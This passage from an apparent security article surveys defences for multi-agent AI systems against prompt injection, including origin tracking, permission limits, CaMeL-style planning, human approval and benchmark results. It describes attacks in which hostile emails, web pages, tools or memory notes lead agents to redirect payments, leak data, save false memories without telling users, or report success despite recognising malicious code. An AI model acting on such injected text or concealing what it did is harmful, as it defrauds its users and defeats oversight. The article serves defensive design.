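*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that signing messages and recording their origins cut the rate of successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8% on models from 2024. Signatures alone probably don't explain the drop, because a hijacked agent can sign what it sends.

An origin record lists the sources that contributed to a message. Trail of Bits recommends extending the record as content moves through the system, and having software outside the model block any step that the record rules out. A cautious version of the rule is that a message inherits the origins of everything its author read:

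O(m) = {author} ∪ O(x₁) ∪ … ∪ O(xₖ)

Here O(m) is the set of origins of message m, and x₁ to xₖ are the inputs in its author's context. The system allows an action only if every origin is permitted to influence it. In the purchasing system, the origins of a request to change bank details that began in the catalogue would include the catalogue connector. If the connector is not permitted to influence bank details, the system refuses the request, however convincing the orchestrator's message is.

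The software that carries the messages has to keep this record, because a hijacked model could omit a source. The record also has to stay attached to content when it is stored. Otherwise, once an account number from a stranger's email was saved in the supplier record, nothing would show where it came from.

The rule also blocks legitimate work, because once an agent has read one outside page, everything it writes in that context has that page recorded as an origin. Starting each task in a fresh context reduces the problem. A person can also confirm a particular value independently, and the system can then record that person as the value's origin.

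Restricted message formats leave less room for instructions. The research agent could be limited to returning only a product number, a price, a supplier chosen from a fixed list and one of a few status codes. Its messages would then have no text field that could carry a false error report from a web page to the orchestrator. A required field for safety warnings could also have stopped the CrewAI runs in which the coding agent recognised malicious code but reported success, if the software had halted whenever that field contained a warning.

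A format doesn't guarantee that a value is true, so a hijacked research agent could still name the wrong supplier. The format also prevents the agent from explaining an unexpected problem to the orchestrator. A designer can partly address this by having the agent send free-text explanations to a person and only codes to other agents.

### Authority and permitted calls

Delegating a task should not increase the authority behind it. If a request passes through n agents, and Pᵢ is the set of actions that agent i may perform or request for this task, the request should carry only the permissions that they share:

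P(request) = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Adding an agent to the chain can shrink this set but never enlarge it. In the ADK repository, by contrast, a comment from the limited triage agent could start a more powerful agent.

The set has to include the actions an agent may request as well as those it may perform. For example, the orchestrator can't edit the supplier record, but it needs the right to request that the mail agent do so. The research agent doesn't need that right. The chain should also include agents whose content prompted the request, even if they requested nothing, and the origin record can supply their names. The drawback is that a specialist agent can no longer act for an agent that lacks the relevant right, and designers sometimes add a specialist for that purpose.

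Rules about which agents each agent may call deal directly with the order of events. The four agents in the purchasing system could exchange messages in 12 directions, and the design uses four of them. Blocking the other eight is worthwhile, but it would not stop an attack that travels from the catalogue through the research agent and orchestrator to the mail agent, because the system uses every link on that route. A separate list of permitted calls for each task would stop it, because comparing products doesn't require changing the supplier record.

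*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, a defence against control-flow hijacking that makes such a list for each task. Before the task begins, a language model uses trusted information to draw up a graph of legitimate calls and a written rule for each call. During the task, ordinary software checks every action against the graph, and a language model then judges whether the action's content and context follow the rule.

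The graph check is more reliable than the judging model's check. The software will always reject a call that the graph leaves out, whatever a web page contains. The judging model can make mistakes, and the model that writes the rules may make them too loose, which would leave a gap for the whole task. These weaknesses matter most when the task needs a dangerous combination of capabilities. If a user asks for an online data set and an analysis of it in code, the graph has to permit both web access and code execution, so protection depends on the written rules and the judge.

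The restrictions also remove some of the adaptability that makes multi-agent systems useful. If a supplier's website is down, an unrestricted orchestrator could ask the mail agent to look for the price in an old quote. With a fixed graph, the task stops unless the planner had included that call. The planner could make a new graph, but only from the user's request and other trusted information. If it also read the failed page, an attacker could influence which calls the new graph allowed.

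Trail of Bits advises designers to ask first whether they need a multi-agent system, because a fixed workflow with a few limited agent steps is often enough. For example, an ordinary program could pay regular suppliers each month using a list of their confirmed accounts, and no message from another agent could change what it does.

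## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Checks on components and messages will miss some attacks, so a designer should also plan for an agent that is already acting on an attacker's text. Such text causes harm only if it enters an agent's context, changes the agent's goal or next step, and persists until the agent can act on it, and if the agent has enough permission to do damage.

In the purchasing system, a false account number from an email stays in the supplier record until the monthly payment. The company can't keep out email from strangers or be sure how a model will respond to it. It has more control over how long text from those emails is stored and what the agents are allowed to do.

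The user's request also affects how easily outside content can change the agent's next step. A specific request, such as "pay the March invoice from this supplier", is safer than an open-ended one, such as "deal with my inbox". *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. With no defence, a standard attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 36.2% of cases when the user gave the action and all its details, 54.6% when a detail such as the payee came from a document, and 83.3% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. GPT-5.4-mini was much more resistant, but its rates rose in the same order, from 1.6% to 8.0% to 25.0%. The last group had only 24 cases, so its rates are rough.

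### Three forms of goal hijack

A goal hijack can replace the user's goal or add another. An attacker can also leave the goal unchanged and give the agent a false belief that makes a harmful step seem to serve the user.

| Form | Example in the purchasing system | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced goal | The research agent, asked for the cheapest printer, promotes one brand instead | Comparing the result with the request |
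| Added goal | The mail agent summarises a quote as asked, and also forwards it to a competitor | Comparing every action with the request, because the summary looks normal |
| False belief | The payments agent pays the wrong account because the record says the supplier has changed banks | Confirming the fact with an independent source |

An attacker can change an agent's goal gradually. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that develop over many steps, describes a shopping agent whose user wants low prices. The agent reads a series of product pages that each subtly promote other priorities, such as a brand, and these shift the agent's own priorities. The attack requires the attacker to influence many of the pages the agent reads. A filter that judges one page at a time could pass them all. A fixed rule that ranks the final choices by price would catch the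 change.

False beliefs are harder to catch because the agent is still working on the user's task. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker sent an email disguised as a notice from the IT department. The agent saved the email's false claim about outgoing mail alongside three genuine facts, without marking it as less authoritative. In a later session, the agent treated the claim as an established procedure and added an extra recipient to an email.

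The attack needed an agent that could save claims from email and choose who received its messages. The agent copied a false claim from a stranger's message into its own record of company procedure. In one version of the test, a monitor examined this change to memory and wrongly allowed it. Two controls don't depend on such a judgement. The system can store the source of each claim, and the mail program can check the full list of recipients, including blind copies.

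### Persistence in documents and memory

Many agents search a collection of documents and load the relevant ones into their context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Hostile text in one of those documents can take effect whenever a search retrieves that document, for as long as it stays in the collection.

An agent's long-term memory consists of notes it keeps about its users, procedures and past tasks. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that a poisoned note can stay dormant until a later task leads the agent to retrieve related memories. Memory can be harder to clean than a document collection because the agent may have rewritten the attacker's claim in its own words. Deleting the email that introduced the claim, for example, would then leave the claim in memory.

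Persistent memory lets an attack cause harm long after the session in which it began. The log of the harmful session may contain no hostile content, only a note the agent wrote weeks earlier. To trace the attack, an investigator needs the note's date and source, and the log of the session that created it. If a company deletes logs after 30 days but keeps memories indefinitely, a poisoned note can outlast the evidence of where it came from. Companies should therefore keep records of memory changes for at least as long as they keep the memories themselves.

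Companies have already tried to plant lasting memories in other people's assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) described 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, which its researchers found over 60 days in links sent by email. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and their websites offered buttons that promised to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Clicking a button opened the assistant with a pre-filled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source.

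The attempts could succeed only if a user clicked the button and the assistant accepted the request and saved the preference. The instruction came from a company's website but, once saved, looked like the user's own preference. It was meant to bias later recommendations, perhaps long after the user had forgotten the click. Users can review and delete saved memories, and security teams can search email for links that carry such requests.

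Microsoft observed attempts to make assistants save the instruction, so the case doesn't show how many saved it or gave biased advice because of it. Results varied between assistants, and several behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a contract based on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

A laboratory test gives a better idea of what a skilled attacker could achieve. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent each agent one malicious email among ordinary ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

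The attack needed an agent that read strangers' email and could change its own memory. The researchers had trained a model specifically to write the emails, so an ordinary attacker would probably succeed less often. But the user had little chance to notice the attack, because these agents normally hide their tool calls and some check email in the background while the user is away. The memory software could notify the user whenever outside content changes a memory, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention it.

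### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warns against giving one agent untrusted input, private data and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use the untrusted input to influence the agent and make it send out the private data. The data can leave in a request to a website as well as in an email.

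The mail agent in the purchasing system meets all three conditions, since it reads strangers' email, has access to the company's mailbox and can send messages. Suppose the company notices this and divides its work among three agents:

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, which sees only new email | Yes | No | No |
| Archivist, which searches old contracts and quotes | No | Yes | No |
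| Sender, which emails suppliers | No | No | Yes |
| The three together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent would now pass an individual review. But a hostile email could still influence the reader's summary. That summary could lead the orchestrator to request a contract from the archivist and pass it to the sender, so the data would still leave the system, only through more steps.

A reviewer should therefore use the map of the system to apply Willison's conditions to every group of agents that can influence one another. Dividing the work among agents helps only if something outside the models also restricts the connections between them. For example, the company could let the sender use only fixed templates with no room for text from the archive.

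Other harms need fewer conditions:

| Harm | Private data needed? | Outside communication needed? | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a contract | Yes | Yes | Reading the contract and sending data out |
| Paying the wrong account | No | Only the payment itself | Making payments, or changing a record that payments rely on |
| Deleting files | No | No | Deleting files |
| Giving biased advice | No | No | Answering the user |

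For all four, the attacker still needs a way to influence an agent. A system can pass Willison's test and still be dangerous, because blocking outgoing traffic would prevent the theft of the contract but not the deletion of files.

### Credentials, identities and isolation

A credential should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. For example, the payments agent could pay an approved invoice with a token that works for ten minutes and can send only the invoiced amount to the confirmed account. If someone hijacked the agent during those ten minutes, it still couldn't make a second payment.

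Default permissions are often much broader. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks deployed an agent with a malicious tool on Google's Vertex AI platform. The tool obtained the credentials of the agent's default identity, which could read every stored file in the customer's cloud project and some of Google's private software. The attack needed both the malicious tool and the broad default rights to spread from one agent to the whole project. Google recommends replacing the default identity with a dedicated account that has only the rights the agent needs.

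The same test shows why a second limit is useful. The default access tokens covered services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but using those services also required a separate permission that the agent's identity lacked by default.

A hijacked agent can misuse a tool it is permitted to use. In an example from *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026), Alice asks an agent to refund Bob $1,500, but an attacker has written a note in the transaction history to make the agent send the same amount to someone else. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a rule that checks only those would allow the attacker's payment if it allowed Bob's refund. The control has to compare the recipient with Alice's request.

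Software can derive such limits from the request, but this works badly when the request doesn't determine what the agent will need. AutoDojo tested Progent, a defence that writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent works. With GPT-4o-mini on ordinary banking, messaging and travel tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 52.4% to 7.7%, while the task completion rate when there was no attack fell only from 66.7% to 63.2%. On more open-ended tasks, the completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%.

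Each agent should also have its own identity, so the system can give it different rights and trace its actions. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent that signs every change to the database with its own key. When it refunds $149 for a damaged order, the database checks the signature before saving the refund. If someone later changes the amount directly in the database, the signature no longer matches. The signature doesn't show that the refund was justified, so a separate check must refuse any refund larger than the order.

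Running the code an agent writes in isolation protects the rest of the machine. Saboo and Dong's agent writes a short program to calculate a restocking fee. The program runs in a sandbox with no network connection, little memory and a five-second time limit. If it is malicious, it can't send the machine's credentials to an attacker. It could still return the wrong fee, so the system should check the result before using it.

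An agent usually needs some network access outside its sandbox. The research agent could be allowed to connect only to the catalogue server, and the mail agent to reply only to addresses that a person has confirmed. These limits belong in the network and the mail server, where a hijacked agent can't change them. Data can still leave through an approved destination. For instance, if an attacker controls the catalogue server, the research agent's search terms could carry confidential information to it.

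### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content

In a plan-then-execute design, an agent chooses its steps before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of this week's supplier email. The plan might be to read the messages, summarise them and show the manager the summary. A hostile email could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a payment, because ordinary software carries out only the steps in the plan.

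This protection also depends on keeping untrusted content away from the planner in later turns. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks in which outside text in one task's results stays in an orchestrator's context and takes effect after the user's next message. These attacks require an orchestrator that makes its next plan from a conversation containing that text. The agent then takes an action the user didn't request. The remedy is to build every plan from trusted input alone.

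A designer can also use two models to handle instructions and data separately. The privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. If a manager wants the delivery date from a supplier's email, the quarantined model can return it, and software can reject any output that isn't a date.

A looser version gives the privileged model a summary of the content. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, a quarantined model summarises everything that tools return before the privileged model sees it. This defence doesn't block any actions, and hostile instructions could survive in the summary.

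Some requests don't suit either design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the models doesn't work for a task whose steps are in untrusted data, such as following the instructions on a web page. Separation also doesn't guarantee that the values passed to a tool are safe. An attacker who can't add a payment might still change the account number in one that the user requested.

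### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines two models with rules about where data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted content, the quarantined model extracts it.
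4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, fixed rules examine the tool, the values and their labels, then allow or refuse the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a message about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a second message to the plan, because the planner never reads the posts. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to extract the wrong address. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted source, so a rule can block the message, but the same rule would also block a message to the correct address.

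*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked definitions to analyse designs like this. In one example plan with CaMeL-style labels, security holds however the quarantined model behaves, because the system blocks any message that would break the rules. But private data can leak if an attacker can see refused requests and their contents. Showing only the refused tool's name avoids this, so designers should keep other details out of any error message an outsider can read.

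### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Two studies from 2026 compare how many tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL. AutoDojo measured this with no attack, while Ma, Hariri and colleagues measured it under attack and on a wider set of tasks.

| Test | Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo, no attack | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 40.4 |
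| AutoDojo, no attack | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 24.6 |
| AutoDojo, no attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 35.1 |
| AutoDojo, no attack | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 50.9 |
| AutoDojo, no attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 29.8 |
| MetaPermit, under attack | MiniMax-M2.7 | 62.8% | 25.8% | 36.9 |
| MetaPermit, under attack | Qwen3-235B | 62.4% | 42.2% | 20.2 |

The last two rows, from September 2026, are the latest measurements of how CaMeL affects task completion. Agents using CaMeL completed no tasks in three open-ended sets, which covered shopping, software development and daily life. These tasks often require an agent to decide what to do after reading something, which a fixed plan makes difficult. On office tasks, however, Qwen3-235B completed 74.0% with CaMeL and 65.2% without it.

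CaMeL did provide strong protection. In AutoDojo, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded at most 1.8% of the time. In the September tests, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to 0.5% on Qwen3-235B. On MiniMax-M2.7, the rate was only 2.9% without any defence, so CaMeL could reduce it by at most 2.9 percentage points, while the share of tasks completed fell by 37 points.

Earlier accounts of CaMeL were more favourable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Ma, Hariri and colleagues cite an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks but used 2.8 times as many tokens. The choice of models and tasks may explain much of the difference. Both teams behind the table have developed rival defences, which gives them a reason to emphasise CaMeL's drawbacks.

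However, Nikolaou and colleagues, who extend CaMeL rather than compete with it, also found low completion. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. They didn't test an undefended agent, so CaMeL may not have caused all 48 failures. In 22 of the failures, the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, and they expect stronger planning models to help. In another 17, the security rules blocked the plan in both CaMeL and their extension.

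None of these tests used the strongest models available in late 2026, which may write better plans. But better plans won't prevent refusals when a task needs a value from an untrusted source. For now, CaMeL suits work with predictable steps, such as a monthly invoice run. A company could leave open-ended research to another agent that has no access to private data and can't take harmful actions.

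### Human approval

A person may notice a problem that no rule anticipated, but only if the approval request shows what is about to happen. If the mail agent wants to change a supplier's bank details, the approver needs to see:

- the supplier, with the old and new account numbers
- where the new number came from, such as an email from an unfamiliar address
- which payments will use it, and when
- whether the company could reverse the change and any payments that follow

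Ordinary software should take these facts from the proposed action and the origin record, because an agent that writes the request can leave out the unfamiliar address or describe the change as a routine correction. The approval should apply only to the exact action on the screen. If the account number changes afterwards, the system should ask again.

A hijacked agent can mislead an approver without misdescribing any single action. It could divide a transfer into small payments, or send so many harmless requests that the approver stops reading them. It could also alter the evidence, as in the ADK repository, where an attacker could have forged a record of review. The system should therefore group related actions into one request, limit how many requests an agent can make, and let the approver check facts with a source the agent can't change, for example by phoning the supplier.

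Software can also forge the approval itself. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome. The assistant didn't check whether a click was real, so a malicious extension in the same browser could imitate the user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks. These could make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attack let one extension act through another that had more access. Manifold rated the flaw more serious when the user had let the assistant act without asking for approval. The assistant should verify that a click came from the user, and a confirmation on a separate device would protect especially sensitive actions.

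Approval takes time, so a company should reserve it for actions where it is likely to prevent enough harm. Approval is worthwhile when:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss it would cause, d is the chance that the approver would catch it, and c is the cost of the approver's time and the delay. Suppose one change of bank details in 2,000 is fraudulent, a fraud costs $40,000 on average, and a phone call catches half of them. Each call then saves $10 on average, so it's worth making if it costs less than that. If the approver sees only the agent's own summary, d may be close to zero, and the approval would take time without preventing much.

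| Action | Ask a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a catalogue or drafting a reply | No | It happens often and does little harm by itself |
| Paying a confirmed supplier the expected amount | Usually not | A fixed rule can check the account and the amount |
| Paying a new account or changing bank details | Yes | The company may not recover the money |
| Sending confidential files to a new recipient | Yes | Nobody can reliably take the files back |
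| Permanently deleting records | Yes, unless a protected backup exists | The loss may be permanent |
| Changing an agent's permissions or standing instructions | Yes | The change affects every later task |

Once a company has chosen these actions, software should enforce the approval requirement. CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require one event to happen before another. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. In one of their examples, a security agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. If the plan omits that step, the software rejects it and reports the missing step to the planner.

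They also tested a request in which the user said time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. The extension rejected the resulting plan, while a simplified version of CaMeL allowed it. The researchers designed the test around rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result is weak evidence of how the two systems compare in general. No attacker was involved, but a company may want the approval rule to apply to its own staff even when they are in a hurry.

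## Choosing which links to cut

Every control costs money, staff time or useful work, so a company has to decide which links to deal with first. In the purchasing system, it could filter suppliers' email, stop the mail agent from editing the supplier record, have the manager verify each payee, or make the payment service refuse unfamiliar accounts. Six questions help to compare these options:

- How many paths to the harm use the link? All four routes to the bank end in a payment, but only two begin with email.
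- Does the company control the link? It can change its own agents' permissions, but another firm owns the catalogue connector and a developer elsewhere trains the model.
- Does the control remove a condition the attack needs, or only make that condition less likely to hold?
- How much useful work would the control prevent or delay?
- How much upkeep does it need? A filter has to keep up with new attacks, while a permission needs attention mainly when the company's own system changes.
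- What happens if the control fails? A payment service that loses its list of approved accounts can refuse every payment, and someone will soon notice. A filter that misses an email gives no sign of it.

| Control | Routes affected | Effect on the link | Cost to useful work | Upkeep | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service accepts only approved accounts | 4 of 4 | Removes a condition | A phone call for each new account | Keeping the list correct | A wrong entry reopens every route to that account |
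| Mail agent can't edit the supplier record | 2 of 4 | Removes a condition | A person enters new bank details | Checking after each change in permissions | Both routes through the record reopen |
| Manager verifies each payee independently | 2 of 4 | Lowers a probability | Delay to each request | Training and time | A false payee looks approved |
| Filter on incoming email | 2 of 4 | Lowers a probability | Some genuine email goes missing | Frequent updates | Nobody notices the missed email |

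For this harm, the approved list does best because it covers every route and the company can state the rule exactly.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

Take the short route, on which a false notice in an email changes the supplier record and the next monthly payment goes to the wrong account. Suppose a hostile email reaches the mail agent 90% of the time. The agent then changes the bank details 50% of the time, the change goes unnoticed until payment day 60% of the time, and the payments agent pays the new account 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier links have succeeded:

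P(path) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216, or 21.6%

A filter that stops 90% of the hostile emails reduces this to 2.16% per attempt. That looks like a good result until the attacker tries again. Over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0216 and n = 50, this is about 66%.

| Control on the short route | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
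|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Filter that stops 90% | 2.16% | 20% | 66% |
| Filter that stops 99% | 0.22% | 2% | 10% |
| Mail agent can't edit the record | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the mail agent's permission to edit the record closes this path because it reduces one of the four probabilities to zero. The path stays closed however many emails arrive, as long as the database enforces the restriction. Telling the agent not to edit the record would only make an edit less likely.

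Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same email 50 times and the filter gives the same result each time, the later copies add little to the chance of success, which could then be well below 66%. But an attacker who learns which emails get through could raise it above 66%.

### Alternative paths and shared failures

Closing one path can still leave the company exposed. The table compares the controls on both email routes together, assuming that the route through the orchestrator and the manager works 5% of the time and that the two routes are independent.

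| Control | 1 attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Filter that stops 90% of hostile emails | 2.6% | 74% |
| Mail agent can't edit the record | 5% | 92% |
| Both | 0.5% | 22% |
| Payment service accepts only approved accounts | 0% while the list is correct | 0% while the list is correct |

In this example, the filter works better than removing the permission because it acts on both email routes, and only one of them depends on the permission. Removing a condition is therefore not always the better choice if other paths stay open.

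A shared failure occurs when one cause defeats several controls. Two filters that each miss 10% of hostile emails would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated. But if both use similar models, the second might miss 60% of the emails that got past the first, so together they would miss 6%. On the short route, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would then be about 48% instead of 10%.

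Controls outside the model can also fail together. If one administrator's account can edit both the approved list and the agents' permissions, an attacker who steals that account defeats both controls. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a four-agent system that avoids this kind of failure. Its permission check, which tests whether a request fits the task, is separate from its signature check, so an attacker who has the signing key still has to pass the permission check.

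### Which stages have defences

Brodt and colleagues assessed 21 kinds of defence against the stages of their kill chain. They classed each defence as preventing an attack, making it less likely or limiting its damage. They also rated each defence's deployment effort, upkeep and effect on usability on three-level scales.

Eight of the 21 mainly address the first two stages, in which hostile text enters a model's context and gets past the model's restrictions. Seven address the final harmful action, three address lateral movement and three address command and control. None addresses reconnaissance, which matters only for attack paths that require it.

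The three defences against lateral movement are giving an agent only the tools its current step needs, isolating sensitive data from the model, and detecting text that copies itself. Only the third targets spread between users' systems, and it works after the first infection.

Brodt and colleagues classed two defences as purely preventive, separating instructions from data and running actions in a sandbox, and gave both the worst rating for usability and deployment effort. Input filters were easy to deploy and barely affected users, but needed constant updates. The researchers concluded that every preventive defence significantly reduces usability. Their ratings are slightly less severe, because they say that policy engines can also prevent attacks and that the effect on usability depends on the policy.

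The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and ran no experiments to test them. The classes can also mislead someone working on a particular path. The paper classes narrow tool access as reducing harm rather than preventing attacks, which is fair for attacks in general, but on the short email route, removing one permission prevents the fraudulent payment altogether.

### Four defences in a six-agent system

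In an experiment published in September 2026, Paul and Nandy tested defences in a system that analyses companies' financial filings. The system has an orchestrator and five agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. They tested 14 attack routes with 50 attacks each on three models from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the models. Together, four defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

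| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool output (4 routes) | Messages between agents (4 routes) | Manipulating the orchestrator (3 routes) | Average over 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages with origin records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Checking and cleaning text at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
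| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Detecting unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last column shows the average of the category results, weighted by the number of routes in each. For the combined defences this average is 3.2%, but the paper reports a total of 4.2% and doesn't explain why. The difference hardly affects the conclusion.

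Each defence mainly protected its own part of the system. Signing did nothing to stop attacks through hostile tool output, and cleaning text at each agent did nothing to stop attacks through messages between agents, even though the cleaner also inspected those messages.

Limiting permissions came last on average, yet it stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges. The averages weight different harms equally, so a corrupted report counts as much as a forbidden tool call, although a company might consider the tool call far worse. A designer who ranked the defences by the last column alone would put limiting permissions at the bottom, largely without regard to the size of the loss.

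Paul and Nandy did not adapt their attacks to the four defences. They had revised failed attacks until they got past the agents' instructions, but then used the same 50 for each route. They cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The 4.2% result is for fixed attacks on older models, so a determined attacker might do much better.

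The four defences may also fail on some of the same attacks on the orchestrator. If they worked independently, about 1.3% of attacks would get past all four, based on multiplying the share that each let through. The measured rate was 3.4%, not much lower than the 4.5% for the anomaly detector alone. In 150 attempts, the predicted rate amounts to about two successes and the measured rate to about five, so the difference could be chance. In the other three categories, the combined defences did slightly better than the same calculation predicts.

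The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. The text classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in a workflow, about 30% of workflows would have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed, so the effect on useful work is unclear.

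### When defences break the agent

A low attack success rate can mean that the defences have stopped the agent from doing anything. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested 13 defences alone and in ordered combinations of up to four. Each of the 66 arrangements, including an undefended agent, had 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs. These November 2026 results come from a single agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't measure attacks between agents.

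The researchers also ran 100 attacks tailored to each of three combinations, and repeated the same attacks on an undefended agent.

| Arrangement | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Tailored attacks without defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 13.3% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Marking outside text and restricting tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
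| Checking actions and cleaning tool output | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Four defences | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The agent completed two of 40 ordinary tasks with four defences and 31 with the pair in the second row. With the pair, it also used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent and resisted tailored attacks just as well as it did with four defences. Someone who looked only at fixed attacks might have chosen the four defences because 0.0% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 0.4% for the pair, a difference of one attack in 240.

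Most of the lost work came from defences interfering with one another. Of the 38 tasks that failed with four defences, Chen and colleagues traced 30 to interactions between defences and six to a single defence. In another combination, one defence added marker characters to outside text, including a file's identification number, so the next tool couldn't find the file. Preserving information that later defences needed raised the four-defence agent's completion rate from 5% to 35%, and none of the fixed attacks succeeded.

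Such repairs can also work for other combinations of defences. Chen and colleagues gave a coding agent 11 rules drawn from their experiments and asked it to repair six new pairs of defences. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 66.7% to 100%, although the test used only eight such tasks for each pair.

Combining defences that act at different points worked better than adding more text processing. Pairs that combined a text defence with a restriction or check on actions let through an average of 1.7% of fixed attacks, compared with 7.1% for pairs that only processed text. This comparison is rough because the two groups contained different defences, but it is consistent with text defences failing on the same attacks. The same wording can defeat two text defences, while a restriction on tools doesn't depend on recognising that wording.

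The choice of model also affects every path. Without defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time on Qwen-Max and 0.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A more resistant model is worth having, but it only lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, so an attacker who keeps trying can still get through.

### What six national agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance written jointly by six national agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026), recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need, checking authorisation for every request, and using several overlapping controls. It says input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

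One of its hypothetical scenarios closely resembles the purchasing system. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The attack needs the excessive permissions to spread from the tool to the company's financial systems. The logs look normal because the trusted agent performs every action. Narrower permissions, checked again at each request, would limit the damage.

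The experiments support the advice on permissions better than the advice to overlap controls. Chen and colleagues found that extra layers can destroy an agent's usefulness without making it more resistant to tailored attacks. Layers are more likely to help if they act on different links and the company tests them together. The guidance also suggests having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but Brodt and colleagues warn that agents checking one another can all make the same mistake.

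The agencies go beyond the choice between filters and permissions and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A payments agent with access to the company's bank account would not qualify, so by this standard the company should use an ordinary program to make the payments. The agencies prefer "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", but they do not give success rates or rank their many recommendations. In July, ASD (2026), the Australian agency that the centre is part of, repeated its warnings about privilege escalation and cascading failures while still encouraging organisations to adopt AI.

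### Permissions or inputs first?

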